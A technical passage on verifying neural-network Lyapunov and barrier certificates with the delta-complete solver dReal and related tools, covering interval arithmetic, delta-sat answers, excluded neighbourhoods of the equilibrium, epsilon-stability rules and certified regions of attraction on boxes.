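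*Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) tests the width of the computed interval instead. If this interval contains zero and is narrower than δ, every value of f on the box is within δ of zero, so delta-sat is correct. To make sure the search ends, the paper requires the computed interval to shrink in proportion to the box until the interval is about δ wide. It credits Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle with pointing out the technical difficulties this requirement avoids.

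When the solver returns unsat, the pieces it has discarded cover the whole region. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) builds a separately checkable proof from the steps of the search.

### dReal

dReal is an open-source solver that implements this search. Gao, Kong and Clarke assembled an early version from existing packages: OpenSMT for the logical part, RealPaver for interval constraint propagation and CAPD for enclosing the solutions of differential equations. The current version, dReal 4, relies on the interval library IBEX, the linear-programming solver CLP and the optimisation library NLopt. Its default δ is 0.001. Users can switch on a "polytope contractor", which encloses the constraints in linear inequalities and uses linear programming to shrink the box.

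Its documentation has an example that shows where the search stops. The query asks for x, y and z between 0 and 10 with sin(x) + cos(y) = z, and δ is 0.001. dReal returns this box:

| Variable | Interval |
|---|---|
| x | [1.24723, 1.24758] |
| y | [8.92906, 8.92976] |
| z | [0.06815, 0.06859] |

Interval arithmetic on the returned x and y gives [0.06815, 0.06859] for sin(x) + cos(y), the same interval as for z, so pruning has cut z down to the values that the equation allows. The interval for the difference sin(x) + cos(y) - z is about 0.0009 wide, just under the limit of 0.001.

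The number of variables is a poor guide to the running time. In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, a heart model with 616 variables took dReal about 5.6 hours, while a bouncing ball with 246 variables took 0.3 seconds. Both queries describe a trajectory over many steps, with separate variables for each step. Fixing the early variables nearly determines the later ones, so pruning can probably replace much of the splitting. In a certificate query, by contrast, the state variables are independent, and the solver may have to split along all of them. The order of splits also matters, and Zufferey (2016) listed more efficient search heuristics first among future work on dReal.

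dReal has no built-in notion of a network layer. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, wrote their own software to convert networks into the scalar formulas that dReal accepts. One of their queries concerned a car's distance to a lane marker and its angle to the lane. A first network turned these two numbers into an image of 16 by 16 pixels, and a second network, with 64 tanh neurons, estimated the distance from the image. dReal had to check that the estimate was within 0.25 metres of the true distance. Serrano and colleagues divided the region into 400 cells before calling the solver, and tested the centre of each cell first to find easy failures. The query has only two free variables, but the formula passes them through hundreds of neurons.

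### Why repeated variables loosen the bounds

The cubic example shows what happens when a variable appears more than once in a formula. The Lie derivative of V = x^2 can be written in three equivalent ways. On [0.03, 0.9], interval arithmetic gives a different result for each:

| Formula | Computed interval |
|---|---|
| -2x^2 + 2x^4 | [-1.62, 1.31] |
| -2x^2(1 - x^2) | [-1.62, -0.0003] |
| 2(x^2 - 1/2)^2 - 1/2 | [-0.5, -0.0018] |

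The interval computed from -2x^2 + 2x^4 contains zero, so it doesn't settle the query. The equivalent form -2x^2(1 - x^2) gives an entirely negative interval, so the solver discards the whole region and returns unsat without splitting it.

The difference arises because interval arithmetic bounds each occurrence of x separately, which is known as the dependency problem. The upper end of 1.31 comes from putting x = 0.03 into -2x^2 and x = 0.9 into 2x^4, although x can't have both values at once. For example, x - x for x in [0, 1] gives [-1, 1] instead of 0. The variable appears only once in 2(x^2 - 1/2)^2 - 1/2, so the interval is the exact range, apart from rounding.

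A solver given -2x^2 + 2x^4 can still finish, but it takes more steps. If it only splits boxes, it can discard a box [a, b] when -2a^2 + 2b^4 is negative, which means b^2 < a. Repeatedly halving [0.03, 0.9] takes seven splits to produce eight boxes that all meet this condition.

Pruning can also rule out every counterexample without any splits. A counterexample must satisfy x^2 ≤ x^4. Since x is at most 0.9, x^4 is at most 0.9^4, so x is at most 0.9^2 = 0.81. Repeating the argument squares the upper limit each time, to 0.656, 0.430, 0.185, 0.034 and finally 0.001. This is below the lower limit of 0.03, so no state is left.

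A neural network's formula can rarely be rewritten so that each variable appears only once. Every neuron in the first hidden layer usually depends on all the state variables, and every neuron in the next layer combines many of these neurons. The Lie derivative repeats the variables even more, because it multiplies derivatives from every layer by a vector field that contains the same variables.

The loss can compound with depth, even in a network of purely linear layers. Suppose one layer computes u = x + y and v = x - y, and the next computes (u + v)/2 and (u - v)/2. Together, the two layers return x and y unchanged. But if x and y are in [-1, 1], interval arithmetic puts u and v in [-2, 2], and then both outputs in [-2, 2] too. Each further pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs the computed intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges.

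Putting tanh between the layers keeps every neuron's interval within [-1, 1]. But tanh is almost linear near zero, so the intervals computed for small boxes there can still be too wide by nearly the full factor, and the solver needs small boxes to finish. It may need boxes 1,024 times narrower along every variable to cancel a factor of 1,024, which means about a million times as many boxes for a system with two state variables. Trained weights rarely widen the intervals this much, but they mix the inputs in the same way.

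Pruning is also less effective in wide layers. In the cubic example, the constraint relates two terms, so a limit on one limits the other. A constraint on the sum of 50 neurons does little to narrow the range of any one of them, because the other 49 can compensate for changes in its value.

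## What the solver's answers prove, and the difficulty at the equilibrium

A delta-complete solver returns either unsat or delta-sat. Unsat proves the candidate's inequality on the whole region, but delta-sat alone neither proves nor refutes it.

### The two answers

An unsat answer proves the same thing for any δ, whether 10 or 0.000001. A larger δ only lets the solver answer delta-sat in more cases. The proof depends on the solver's code being correct and on the user having entered the right formula.

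When the solver answers delta-sat, it also returns a small box of states. The user can evaluate the original inequality at a state in the box. If the inequality fails, the candidate is wrong. If it holds, the check is inconclusive, because some other state may still violate it. In the cubic example with V = x^2 and δ = 0.001, a solver may return a box around x = 0.02, where the Lie derivative is about -0.0008, which is negative as required. The user can then lower δ and try again, or settle the remaining box by a separate proof, for example in the proof assistant Lean.

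*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) describes the same asymmetry, stating that dReal's rejections can be false alarms but its acceptance guarantees that the controller is stable. The second claim is too strong, because the query that dReal accepts usually leaves out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

### Does delta-sat reveal a fragile system?

Gao and colleagues defend delta-sat on practical grounds. They argue that if a change of size δ is enough to produce a violation, the system is close to failure and an engineer should want to know.

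This is a good argument when the loosened constraints describe the system's motion. For example, a query may follow a trajectory step by step, with constraints that set each state equal to a function of the previous one. Loosening these constraints by δ allows an error of up to δ at each step, much as a small disturbance would. A Lyapunov query has no such constraints. The solver loosens only the bound on the Lie derivative, from 0 to -δ, and leaves the vector field f unchanged.

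A disturbance d added to f changes the Lie derivative by ∇V(x) · d, so the disturbance needed to cause a real violation depends on the gradient of V. At x = 0.02 in the cubic example, the gradient is 0.04 and the Lie derivative is -0.0008. Raising the Lie derivative to zero requires a disturbance of 0.02, which is twenty times δ and as large as the system's speed at that state.

The solver's answer also depends on the scale of V. If V is a Lyapunov function, so is V multiplied by any positive constant, and both prove the same thing about the system. For 0.001x^2 on -0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, the Lie derivative is never below -0.0005, so with δ = 0.001 every state in the region solves the weakened query. For 1000x^2, only states within about 0.0007 of the origin solve it. Multiplying V by 1,000 has the same effect as dividing δ by 1,000. A delta-sat answer may therefore mean only that the network's outputs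 are small compared with δ.

### Barrier queries on the surface B = 0

For a barrier function, a state satisfies the weakened query if |B(x)| ≤ δ and ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ δ, which replaces the surface B(x) = 0 with a band around it. An unsat answer still proves that the surface contains no violations, but the state returned with a delta-sat answer may lie off the surface.

In the rotation example, B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2 has the Lie derivative 0.2(x1^2 + x2^2). On the band, x1^2 + x2^2 is at least 2 - δ, so the Lie derivative is at least 0.2(2 - δ). If δ is below 1/3, this bound is greater than δ, and a delta-complete solver must return unsat. If B is multiplied by 0.001 and δ is set to 0.001, the band stretches from radius 1 to radius √3, and the Lie derivative is at most 0.0006 throughout the band. Since this is below δ, the solver may return a state on the edge of the initial disc, far from the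 surface in the query.

Lowering δ far enough always fixes this problem if the region is closed and bounded and the strict barrier condition holds. Suppose the weakened query had a solution for every δ, however small. As δ shrank, some of these solutions would converge to a state with B = 0 and a Lie derivative of at most zero, which the strict condition forbids. So the weakened query has no solution once δ is small enough.

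The relaxed condition, which allows a Lie derivative of zero on the surface, has no such safeguard. Without damping, the rotation example becomes x1' = x2 and x2' = -x1. Its trajectories move in circles, and B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2 has a Lie derivative of exactly zero. The disc bounded by the circle B = 0 is forward invariant, but every state on the circle satisfies the weakened query for every δ. The argument of Gao and colleagues holds here, because adding 0.001x1 to x1' and 0.001x2 to x2' turns the circles into outward spirals, and the disc is no longer invariant.

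### Why the equilibrium always causes trouble

In every system, f is zero at the origin, so the Lie derivative is zero there whatever V is, and V is zero there too. The origin would therefore be a counterexample if the Lyapunov query did not exclude it. A numerical solver cannot enforce this exclusion, because it weakens the constraint |x| > 0 to |x| ≥ -δ, which every state satisfies. Liu, Meng and colleagues make the same point in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023): when a condition holds with equality at the origin, the origin satisfies its weakened version for every positive δ.

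By continuity, nearby states also solve the weakened query. In the cubic example with V = x^2 and δ = 0.001, these are the states with 2x^2(1 - x^2) ≤ 0.001, which means |x| up to about 0.022. In the rotation example, where V falls more slowly, they fill a disc of radius 0.07. Lowering δ shrinks this neighbourhood but never removes it. For a V that grows like x^2, δ must be 100 times smaller to make the radius 10 times smaller.

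The usual remedy is to remove a neighbourhood of the origin from the region. In the cubic example with δ = 0.001, the result depends on how much the user removes:

| States removed | Decrease query | Positivity query |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| < 0.01 | unsat or delta-sat | unsat or delta-sat |
| \|x\| < 0.03 | unsat | unsat or delta-sat |
| \|x\| < 0.032 | unsat | unsat |

The candidate is correct in every row. Where a cell lists two answers, the solver may return either. The positivity query needs the larger hole because its weakened form, x^2 ≤ 0.001, holds for |x| up to about 0.0316.

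These figures apply when the hole comes from the bounds on x, which the solver does not loosen. If the user writes the hole as a constraint instead, the solver loosens that constraint too. For instance, x^2 ≥ 0.0009 describes the same hole as |x| ≥ 0.03, but with δ = 0.001 the solver weakens it to x^2 ≥ -0.0001, which the origin satisfies.

### Neural Lyapunov Control

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, brought this remedy to neural candidates. Their program trains a controller and a tanh network V together, starting the controller from a standard linear design. dReal then looks for a state with

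x1^2 + ... + xn^2 ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ 0).

Chang and colleagues add counterexamples to the training set, as Fossil does. A spurious counterexample does not affect correctness, because it only adds a training sample. They keep δ much smaller than ε so that the solver returns fewer spurious ones.

They applied the method to four systems: an inverted pendulum, a wheeled vehicle following a path, a hovering fan with six state variables, and a two-link balancing robot. For the pendulum, they report a valid V within distance 6 of the equilibrium, while an older method based on polynomials gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2.

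During training they used ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, and afterwards they repeated the checks with ε = 0.04 for the pendulum and 0.01 for the other systems. In the query above, ε is the square of the hole's radius, but in their algorithm listing it is the radius itself. If the query is right, the hole at ε = 0.25 has radius 0.5 and covers the entire region they report for the two-link robot. In the later check, with ε = 0.01, the hole would still be one fifth as wide as that region.

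For the fan and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An unsat answer then proves only the relaxed conditions. If one of these were "the Lie derivative is below 0.01", for example, V could rise slowly along a trajectory and the Lyapunov argument would no longer apply.

### What an excluded ball leaves unproved

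Chang and colleagues describe a system that passes their check as provably stable and write that the choice of ε and δ does not affect this guarantee. They are right about δ, but the theorem they rely on requires the inequalities to hold at every state except the origin, and the check does not cover the states inside the ball.

A system can misbehave there without affecting the check. Take

x' = -x + 0.01 tanh(200x),

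where the tanh term could come from a neural controller. With V = x^2, the Lie derivative is at most -0.0012 on 0.03 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, so a solver with δ = 0.001 must return unsat for the decrease query. But close to the origin tanh(200x) is about 200x, which makes x' about +x. The origin is unstable, and trajectories that start beside it settle at x = 0.0096 or x = -0.0096.

The check can support practical stability, meaning convergence to a small set around the equilibrium. Let b be the largest value of V on the excluded ball. Choose c greater than b such that the sublevel set V ≤ c is bounded and does not touch the region's outer edge. V decreases along trajectories everywhere in this set outside the ball, so no trajectory leaves the set. V also decreases at some minimum rate there, so every trajectory that starts in the set enters the ball in finite time. A trajectory may leave the ball again,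 but V is at most b when it does and decreases while the trajectory is outside. Every trajectory that starts in the set V ≤ c therefore ends up in the set V ≤ b and stays there.

That set can be much larger than the ball. For V = x1^2 + 100x2^2 and a ball of radius 0.1, b is 1, and the set V ≤ 1 extends to x1 = ±1.

Without a suitable c, the check doesn't support even practical stability. For example, nonzero solutions of x' = x move away from the origin. The function V = 1/(1 + x^2) is positive everywhere and has Lie derivative -2x^2/(1 + x^2)^2, so both inequalities in the query hold outside any ball around the origin. But V is highest at the origin, so no sublevel set encloses the ball. Chang and colleagues penalise a non-zero V(0) during training, but the query does not include V(0) = 0. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, found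 the same omission in another published set of Lyapunov conditions. Those conditions were unsound in general, but the functions generated with them were correct because the method guaranteed V(0) = 0 in another way.

Chang and colleagues justify the hole by saying that states inside it correspond to physically insignificant disturbances. An engineer may reasonably agree if the sensors cannot distinguish 0.01 from zero. That is a judgement about the application, and it supports a claim of practical stability, not convergence to the equilibrium.

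### Epsilon-Lyapunov functions

Another approach is to state the weaker property precisely and give it its own proof rule. Tan and Platzer formalise ε-stability, which they take from Gao and colleagues. For every τ ≥ ε, trajectories that start close enough to the origin must stay within τ of it. Ordinary stability requires this for every τ > 0. The system with the tanh term is ε-stable for ε = 0.01, but it is not stable.

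The rule uses two balls around the origin, one of radius ε and a smaller one of radius ε'. V is an ε-Lyapunov function if there are positive numbers α, β and γ, with β < α, such that

- V(x) ≥ α at every state of the region outside the larger ball,
- V(x) ≤ β at every state in the smaller ball,
- ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ -γ at every state of the region outside the smaller ball.

A trajectory that starts in the smaller ball never leaves the larger one. To leave, it would have to cross the ring between them, entering with V at most β and exiting with V at least α, which is impossible because V falls throughout the ring. Nor can the trajectory stay in the ring forever, because V would have to fall without limit, so it returns to the smaller ball each time it leaves.

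Each of these conditions can hold with a positive margin, including at the origin. In the cubic example with V = x^2 on -0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, take ε = 0.1, ε' = 0.03, α = 0.008, β = 0.003 and γ = 0.0005. V is at least 0.01 outside the ball of radius 0.1 and at most 0.0009 inside the ball of radius 0.03, and the Lie derivative is at most about -0.0018 outside the smaller ball. All three margins exceed 0.001, so a solver with δ = 0.001 must confirm the conditions. The conditions imply that a trajectory starting within 0.03 of the origin never gets further than 0.1 from it.

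If a delta-complete solver confirms this rule's conditions, the system is ε-stable (the soundness theorem). For every ε-Lyapunov function, there is some δ such that the solver must confirm the function at that δ and at every smaller one (the relative completeness theorem). The ordinary Lyapunov conditions have no such completeness guarantee, because no δ is small enough at the origin. The user doesn't have to guess α, β and γ, since bounds on V and its Lie derivative supply them, and a binary search can find ε'.

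The required δ can be extremely small. If V grows like |x|^2, its value at distance ε from the equilibrium is about ε^2, so the gap between α and β shrinks with the square of ε. For a two-variable model of a jet engine, dReal confirmed the conditions at ε = 10^-10 with δ = 10^-20. Tan and Platzer later proved the same ε-stability result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that derives each step from a small set of axioms, though they had to do some of the arithmetic by hand.

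### Epsilon-barrier functions

The corresponding rule for safety checks the surface B = ε instead of B = 0. A function B is an ε-barrier function if B(x) ≥ ε at every initial state and, for some γ > 0, its Lie derivative is at least γ wherever B(x) = ε. B then stays at or above ε along trajectories from the initial states, which leaves a buffer between them and the surface B = 0. Under a mild condition on the set of initial states, a delta-complete solver can always confirm a correct ε-barrier function if δ is small enough.

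As shown earlier, a strict barrier condition on a closed, bounded region already tolerates a small δ. The ε-rule adds an explicit margin, which is useful when a barrier lies close to the true limit of safety. In the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, for example, the origin attracts every trajectory that starts inside a certain closed orbit. For a polynomial V of degree six, dReal confirmed that V = 90 is an ε-barrier with ε = 10^-5 and δ = 10^-4. The curve V = 110 lies outside the closed orbit and is not a barrier.

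The largest test used a model of an engine controller that regulates the air-fuel ratio. The model has four state variables: the pressure in the intake manifold, the air-fuel ratio relative to its ideal value, the controller's estimate of the pressure, and the controller's internal memory. The barrier was 0.01 - z^T P z, where z is the vector of the 14 monomials of degree one and two in the state variables and P is a fixed matrix. dReal confirmed the Lie derivative condition on B = ε. This is good evidence that the rule works for complicated dynamics, but it is not evidence about neural networks, because the barrier is a degree-four polynomial whose coefficients came from simulations.

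A more permissive rule lets trajectories leave the set B ≥ ε for a while. It requires that after a fixed time T, every trajectory that started in this set is strictly inside it again, and that B stays positive until then. In one two-variable example, trajectories leave the set early on and are all back inside by t = 0.4. To check this rule, the solver must enclose whole trajectories instead of evaluating a Lie derivative, which loses much of the advantage of using a barrier function.

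### A separate check near the origin

A proof of convergence to the equilibrium must also cover the states inside the hole. Liu, Meng and colleagues cover them with a quadratic function that is valid near the origin, and use the neural network only further out. They introduced the method in the paper cited above and developed it in a longer one, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023).

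They begin by writing the system as x' = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin and g is the remainder, which vanishes faster than x. The user chooses a positive definite matrix Q and solves PA + A^T P = -Q for P. The quadratic function V_P = x^T P x then has the Lie derivative

-x^T Q x + 2x^T P g(x).

The first term is at most -λ|x|^2, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The derivative is therefore negative away from the origin wherever 2x^T P g(x) ≤ r|x|^2 for some fixed r below λ. Both sides of this inequality are zero at the origin, so dReal may still return a spurious counterexample there.

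Liu and colleagues remove the fault by taking out the factor |x|^2. Let Dg be the matrix of partial derivatives of g. By the mean value theorem, |P g(x)| is at most |x| times the largest norm of P Dg on the line from the origin to x. If x lies in the ellipsoid V_P ≤ c, so does the whole line. It is therefore enough to prove

2‖P Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

on the ellipsoid. At the origin the left side is 0 and the right side is r, so the inequality holds with room to spare and the solver needs no hole.

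In the cubic example, A = -1, g = x^3 and V_P = x^2, which gives P = 1 and Q = 2. The condition becomes 6x^2 ≤ r, and r can be 1.99. On -0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 the left side is at most 1.5, so a solver with δ = 0.001 must return unsat, and every trajectory that starts in this interval converges to the origin. The mean value step reduces the region the method can prove, since the condition fails beyond |x| = 0.58 although V = x^2 is a Lyapunov function up to |x| = 1.

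The neural network W then extends the region. The solver has to prove two more statements, for chosen numbers c1 < c2 and some η > 0:

- wherever c1 ≤ W(x) ≤ c2, the Lie derivative of W is at most -η;
- wherever W(x) ≤ c1, V_P(x) ≤ c.

If the set W ≤ c2 also doesn't touch the boundary of the region, a trajectory that starts in it reaches the set W ≤ c1. The trajectory is then inside the ellipsoid, where it converges to the origin. Neither statement becomes an equality at the origin. The network doesn't have to be zero there either, which helps because training rarely makes it exactly zero.

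In the cubic example with W = tanh(x)^2, the levels c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.5 work. If W ≤ 0.2, then |x| is at most about 0.48, which is inside the interval where convergence is already proved. Where W is between 0.2 and 0.5, its Lie derivative is at most about -0.13. Every trajectory that starts within about 0.88 of the origin therefore converges to the origin itself.

For the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, Liu and colleagues used dReal to verify the ellipse 1.5x1^2 - x1x2 + x2^2 ≤ 0.29. The condition on P Dg first fails at a level of about 0.298, so the verified ellipse is only slightly smaller than the condition allows. In the longer paper, a tanh network with two layers of 30 neurons extended the verified region to 95.6% of the true region of attraction, against 94.2% for a polynomial of degree six. In a stiffer version of the same system, the figures were 85.1% for the network and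 70.9% for the polynomial.

An inverted pendulum with a linear controller gave a stronger result. The remainder g contains only sin(x1) - x1, whose derivative, cos(x1) - 1, always lies between -2 and 0. For the paper's controller and Q, 2‖P Dg‖ is therefore at most about 0.975 at every state, below the chosen r of 0.9999. dReal confirmed this inequality within a millisecond, which proves, without a neural network, that every trajectory converges to the upright position.

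The method requires exponential stability, which means that every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. Every solution of x' = -x^3 converges to the origin, but more slowly than any exponential. Here A is zero, so no suitable P exists. For a polynomial system like this one, an exact solver such as Z3 can prove the Lyapunov conditions up to the origin. If the query also contains a tanh network, the user may have to keep the hole and claim only practical stability.

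## What a check on a bounded region guarantees

The check of a Lyapunov certificate leaves out a ball around the equilibrium, so it doesn't show that V falls there. It also doesn't show by itself that trajectories stay in the checked region, because a trajectory can cross the outer edge while V is still falling.

### Why decrease on a box is not enough

Checkers work on boxes because boxes are easy to bound and to split. Alpha-beta-CROWN, for example, accepts only boxes. But Lyapunov's theorem needs a forward invariant set, usually a sublevel set of V, which has no simple description when V is a neural network. In their 2026 tutorial on the tool, Li and colleagues call this mismatch a central challenge in applying it to control problems.

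In the rotation example, V = x1^2 + x2^2 decreases at every non-zero state of the square [-1, 1]^2. But at the corner (1, 1), x1' = -0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so the trajectory from there leaves the square at once. It later returns only because the same equations hold outside the square, which the check did not cover. If the real system has an extra term 10 ReLU(x1 - 1) in x1', the check gives the same result because the term is zero everywhere in the square, but the trajectory from (1, 1) goes to infinity.

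V certifies the open disc of radius 1 inside the square, because the sublevel sets V ≤ c with c < 1 all lie inside the square and together fill that disc. The disc covers π/4 of the square, or about 79%. In higher dimensions, a ball fills much less of the cube around it, about 8% in six dimensions and 0.25% in ten. Reporting the whole cube as the region of attraction in ten dimensions would overstate the certified volume by a factor of about 400.

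### Keeping the sublevel set inside the box

One way to repair the argument is to prove that V(x) > c at every state on the boundary of the box. Let S be the set of states in the box with V(x) ≤ c, and suppose V decreases along trajectories in S, except in the small set around the equilibrium. If a trajectory starts in S, V cannot rise above c while the trajectory is in the box. To leave the box, the trajectory would have to reach the boundary, where V is above c, so it never leaves and S is forward invariant.

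The solver looks for a counterexample, which is a boundary state with V(x) ≤ c. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and each face fixes one variable, so the check takes 2n queries with n - 1 free variables each. In the rotation example, V = 1 + x2^2 on the face x1 = 1, so every c below 1 passes. Numerical tolerance causes few problems here, because a delta-complete solver must return unsat if V stays above c + δ on the boundary.

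Liu and colleagues use this condition for the regions they verify with dReal. The certified set is only S, the part of the sublevel set inside the box. The network's output may fall below c again outside the box, and the check does not cover those states.

The certified region also cannot extend beyond the box being checked. In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues study the system x1' = x2, x2' = -2x1 + x1^3/3 - x2, whose region of attraction is unbounded. They check the square [-6, 6]^2, so they can certify only a part of the region that lies inside that square, however good the network is.

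In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let the box grow during training. They simulate trajectories from the current estimate of the region and enlarge the box to include the furthest states that converging trajectories reach. They also train V to be close to its upper limit of 1 on the boundary of the box, which keeps the sublevel set away from that boundary. For a double integrator (a mass pushed by a force), their certified region has an area of about 303, against 130 for the best earlier method, which used a fixed box. The fixed box probably explains part of the difference, since their plot shows it limiting the older region. But the methods also differ in how they choose training samples, and the older ones work with discrete-time systems.

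### Letting the sublevel set reach the boundary

The sublevel set may touch the boundary of the box if the vector field does not point outwards there. Let n(x) be the outward normal, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the face. Li and colleagues choose two levels 0 < c1 < c2 and a rate κ > 0, and require that

- if x is in the box and c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2, then ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ -κV(x),
- if x is on the boundary of the box and V(x) ≤ c2, then f(x) · n(x) ≤ 0.

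A trajectory that starts in the part of the box where V ≤ c2 cannot leave it through the surface V = c2, because V is decreasing there, or through a face of the box, because f does not point outward there. While V is between c1 and c2, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(-κt), so the trajectory reaches V ≤ c1 within ln(c2/c1)/κ units of time and then stays there. In the rotation example κ can be 0.2, so with c1 = 0.01 and c2 = 1 this takes at most about 23 units of time. The 2025 paper proved an earlier version of the theorem with strict inequalities and without a rate.

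The level c1 plays the same role as the excluded ball. The tutorial argues that because the set V ≤ c1 is small in practice, the theorem essentially proves that the set V ≤ c2 lies in the region of attraction. The smallness of V ≤ c1 must be checked separately, because neither condition prevents V from also being below c1 around a second stable equilibrium elsewhere in the box, where nearby trajectories would settle. Requiring the set V ≤ c1 to lie inside a verified ellipsoid, as described earlier, rules this out.

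On the face of a box where x_i has its largest value, the outward normal points in the positive x_i direction, so the boundary condition is x_i' ≤ 0. On the opposite face it is x_i' ≥ 0. At a corner, the conditions for all the faces that meet there must hold.

The gain over containment depends on the system. For x1' = -x1, x2' = -x2 with V = x1^2 + x2^2, the field points inwards on the whole boundary of [-1, 1]^2, so c2 can be 2 and the certified set is the entire square. In the rotation example, x1' = -0.1 + x2 on the face x1 = 1, so the field points outwards where x2 exceeds 0.1. The level can therefore rise only from 1 to 1.01, which raises the certified share of the square from 78.5% to about 79.3%.

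Mechanical systems usually resemble the rotation example in this respect. If x1 is a position and x2 is its velocity, then x1' = x2 whatever the controller does. Any state on the face x1 = 1 with a positive velocity moves out of the box, so the sublevel set must avoid all such states. Letting the sublevel set touch the boundary is more useful on the velocity faces, where the controller affects the direction of the vector field.

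### Writing the conditions as disjunctions

Both conditions say that if a state lies in a certain set, then an inequality holds. A box-based checker cannot restrict itself to the sublevel set, but "if P then Q" means the same as "not P, or Q". The two conditions therefore become statements about every x in the box:

- ∇V(x) · f(x) + κV(x) ≤ 0, or V(x) > c2, or V(x) < c1;
- f(x) · n(x) ≤ 0, or x is not on the boundary, or V(x) > c2.

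A sub-box needs no further work once the checker's bounds prove that one of the alternatives holds throughout it. In the cubic example with V = x^2 on [-2, 2], suppose c2 = 0.9 and V only has to decrease, not decrease at the rate κ. On [1, 2], V is at least 1, so V > c2 holds. On [0.9, 1], neither alternative holds throughout, because V is 0.81 at x = 0.9 and the Lie derivative is zero at x = 1. If the checker splits this box at 0.95, V is above 0.9 on the right half and the Lie derivative is at most about -0.16 on the left half.

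This allows the box to be larger than the region of attraction. A check that required decrease on all of [-2, 2] would reject the earlier example, V = x^2. Li and colleagues warn that checking decrease on the whole box first and looking for an invariant set afterwards is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. For a cart balancing a pole, the region of attraction in the 2025 paper fills less than 1% of the training box, so checking the whole box would require decrease at the more than 99% of states outside that region, for no benefit.

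The user is responsible for checking both disjunctions. The tutorial's example program for the Van der Pol oscillator outputs only V and its Lie derivative and tests whether V decreases between two levels. To get a region of attraction from it, the user also needs a check on the boundary.

In discrete time, the system jumps from x to a next state g(x), and it can leave the box without ever being on the boundary. The checker must therefore examine the next state. Let S be the set of states in the box B with V(x) < ρ. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) specifies the region of attraction in this form, and the tutorial gives the condition for it. Assuming that V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, every x in B must satisfy

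(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B), or V(x) ≥ ρ.

To prove this, suppose x is in S. Then the last alternative is false, so g(x) is in the box and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) < ρ. Hence g(x) is also in S. After t steps, V is at most (1 - κ)^t times its starting value, so the state converges to the equilibrium.

This condition mixes "and" with "or", but the checker can split it into 2n + 1 clauses that must all hold, each with two alternatives. One clause is "V decreases, or V(x) ≥ ρ". The others, one for each face of the box, are "g(x) is on the inner side of this face, or V(x) ≥ ρ".

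### Finding the largest certified level

The user wants the largest level at which the conditions hold. Bisection can find it, because conditions that hold at one level also hold at every lower level: lowering the level only removes states that the conditions must cover. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) gives this procedure:

1. Check an initial estimate of the level, for example one from training.
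2. If it passes, multiply it by a fixed factor until a check fails. If it fails, divide by the factor until a check passes. This gives one level that passes and a higher one that fails.
3. Check the midpoint, and replace whichever of the two levels has the same result.
4. Repeat step 3 until the levels are close enough, and return the one that passed.

In the cubic example on [-2, 2], suppose the estimate is 0.4 and the factor is 2. The levels 0.4 and 0.8 pass, and 1.6 fails. The midpoints 1.2 and 1.0 then fail, 0.9 passes, and the highest passing level approaches 1 from below as the search continues. Ten halvings shrink the gap between the highest passing level and the lowest failing level from 0.8 to less than 0.001.

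A failed check near the limit may be a false alarm. With δ = 0.001, dReal may return delta-sat for any level above about 0.9985, although every level below 1 is valid. This happens because dReal loosens both V ≤ c and the bound on the Lie derivative, and the margin shrinks to zero as c approaches 1. After a false alarm or a timeout, the level returned by the search is still valid but may be lower than necessary.

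The highest verified level is a poor measure of quality because it depends on how a network is scaled; only the volumes of the verified regions are comparable. Liu and colleagues train W to approximate a function whose sublevel set W < 1 is exactly the region of attraction. (In the cubic example, x^2 is such a function.) For the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, one of their networks passed up to level 0.84 and covered 87.20% of the true region, while another of the same size passed only up to 0.77 but covered 87.45%. In the longer paper, the highest verified level was 0.898 for the standard oscillator and 0.640 for the stiffer version. Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps below 1 to approximation error and to the need for networks small enough to verify.

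For polynomial candidates, an optimiser can search for the level directly. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) does this for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, after describing each ReLU neuron by polynomial constraints. The method relies on sums of squares, since a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. The rotation example shows the idea. To prove that V ≤ 1 implies x1^2 ≤ 1, subtract 1 - V from 1 - x1^2:

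(1 - x1^2) - (1 - x1^2 - x2^2) = x2^2.

Subtracting 1 - V from 1 - x1^2 leaves a square, so 1 - x1^2 is at least 1 - V, which is non-negative wherever V ≤ 1. In general, the solver also searches for a sum-of-squares multiplier of 1 - V.

Bisection repeats the whole verification at every level it tries. Li and colleagues avoid this in the 2025 paper by changing c1 and c2 during a single run. The program picks the sub-boxes with the worst bounds and searches them for counterexamples. If it finds one, it lowers c2 or raises c1 to exclude it. Sub-boxes that have already passed stay verified, because narrowing the band between c1 and c2 makes the disjunctions easier to satisfy.

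Their check of a planar quadrotor with six state variables covered much less. They used c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.20001, and the run still took about 58 hours. A pass proves that V decreases along trajectories in the thin layer between those two levels, so no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0.2. In effect, 0.2 - V is a barrier function. The check does not show that trajectories inside the set converge to anything, and Li and colleagues claim only forward invariance.

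### Barriers checked on a box

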